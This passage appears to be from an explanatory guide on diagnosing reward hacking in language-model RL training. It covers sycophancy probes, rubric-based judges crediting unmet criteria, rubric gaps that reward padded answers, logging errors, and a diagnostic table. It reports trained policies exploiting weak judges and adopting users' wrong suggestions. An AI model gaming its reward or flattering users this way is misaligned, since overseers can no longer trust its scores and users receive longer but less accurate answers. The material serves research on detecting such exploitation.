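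Another probe added a hint from the user to each factual question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Answers that adopted the wrong suggestion had gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than the others but about the same proxy scores, so their excess was large. But training did not make the policies noticeably more likely to follow wrong suggestions, so sycophancy can't explain much of the growth in excess. To explain a gap that widens during training, a feature has to become more common or add more excess each time it appears.

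The researchers kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so they couldn't tell when these behaviors developed. The policies were also small, and larger ones may encode more facts and produce fewer false claims.

### Grading errors and gaps in the rubric

If the proxy score comes from a judge with a rubric, the judge may have credited criteria that the answer did not meet, or the rubric may have left out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separate these problems with two comparisons. To find grading errors, they have the training judge and a panel of stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same answers. To find gaps in the rubric, they have the stronger judges compare answers with and without it.

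They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

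If the training judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The rate can also rise without new exploitation. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint. As the policy makes fewer real gains, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But other evidence indicates that the weak judge harmed the medical policy. That policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

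The grading errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, such as the required explanation for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. More careful instructions about criteria with several parts might therefore help with either judge, although the researchers didn't test this.

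Using a strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. On the medical run with that judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

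The 78.4% figure depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric. The judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a less one-sided result. No human judges made this comparison. On HealthBench, the same judges rated the trained policy only slightly worse overall. HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics give more weight to penalties, but its questions are also different.

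Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the policy doesn't have the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The check can't reveal a gap in the rubric, though, because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the difference kept shrinking to the end, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the starting policy.

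### Faulty records and missed improvements

Errors in the records can look like exploitation. After reading the raw output of their judge models, Wang and colleagues changed the prompt and the program that extracted the verdicts, and discarded all the earlier verdicts. They also counted features in three series of public models and found that formatting became more common after preference training in all three. A cap of 1,024 tokens had cut off up to 41% of one model's answers, but raising the cap to 3,400 tokens changed the increase in formatting by less than 1 percentage point, so truncation did not explain it.

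The policy may also have improved in a way that the win rate does not reflect. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following. If training makes answers more accurate but plainer, the win rate may stay flat or fall.

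Tasks with known answers can reveal such an improvement. Suppose the win rate stays at 55% while accuracy on 400 questions rises from 60% to 70%. Even if the two accuracy measurements were independent, the rise would be about three standard errors, so the policy has almost certainly become more accurate on questions of this kind. It may still earn some of its extra reward by exploiting the reward model on other prompts.

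### Diagnostic table

Checking the records and rescoring saved answers costs little, so these tests should come before new human ratings or training runs.

| Observed pattern | Explanations that fit | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score rises, win rate stays flat | Exploitation; too few ratings; an improvement that the reference misses | Check whether the win rate's interval excludes the predicted rise. Then run removal tests and measure accuracy on tasks with known answers. |
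| Proxy score rises, a judge model's win rate falls | Exploitation; judge bias against a style that the policy has adopted | Have people compare the best and last checkpoints blind. Show people and the judge the same answers with and without the style. |
| Proxy score, win rate and answer length all rise | Fuller answers; padding that the judge or raters like | Compare raw and length-controlled win rates. Have people compare the answers with shortened versions that keep the content. |
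| All runs jump or drop at the same step | Changed prompts; a new reward model or judge version; a logging bug | Take answers to the same prompts from before and after the step, and rescore them with one version. |
| The average gap grows, but not on individual prompts | A changed mix of prompts | Use only prompts that appear at every checkpoint, and subtract each prompt's own average. |
| One checkpoint differs sharply from its neighbours | Noise; truncated answers; a parsing error | Read the raw outputs, count truncated answers, and repeat the evaluation on new prompts. |
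| One seed diverges and the others do not | A shortcut that only one run found; ordinary variation between seeds | Count the suspected feature in every seed's answers, run removal tests on it, and train more seeds. |
| The training judge's rubric score rises, a stronger judge's does not | Grading errors by the training judge; bias in the stronger judge | Have people grade the criteria on which the judges disagree. |
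| Rubric scores rise under every judge, but judges without the rubric prefer the starting policy | A gap in the rubric; instructions that favour short answers | Have people compare the answers without a rubric, and repeat the judging with different instructions. |
| The policy makes up fewer facts | More honesty; a habit of not answering | Ask similar questions that do have answers. |
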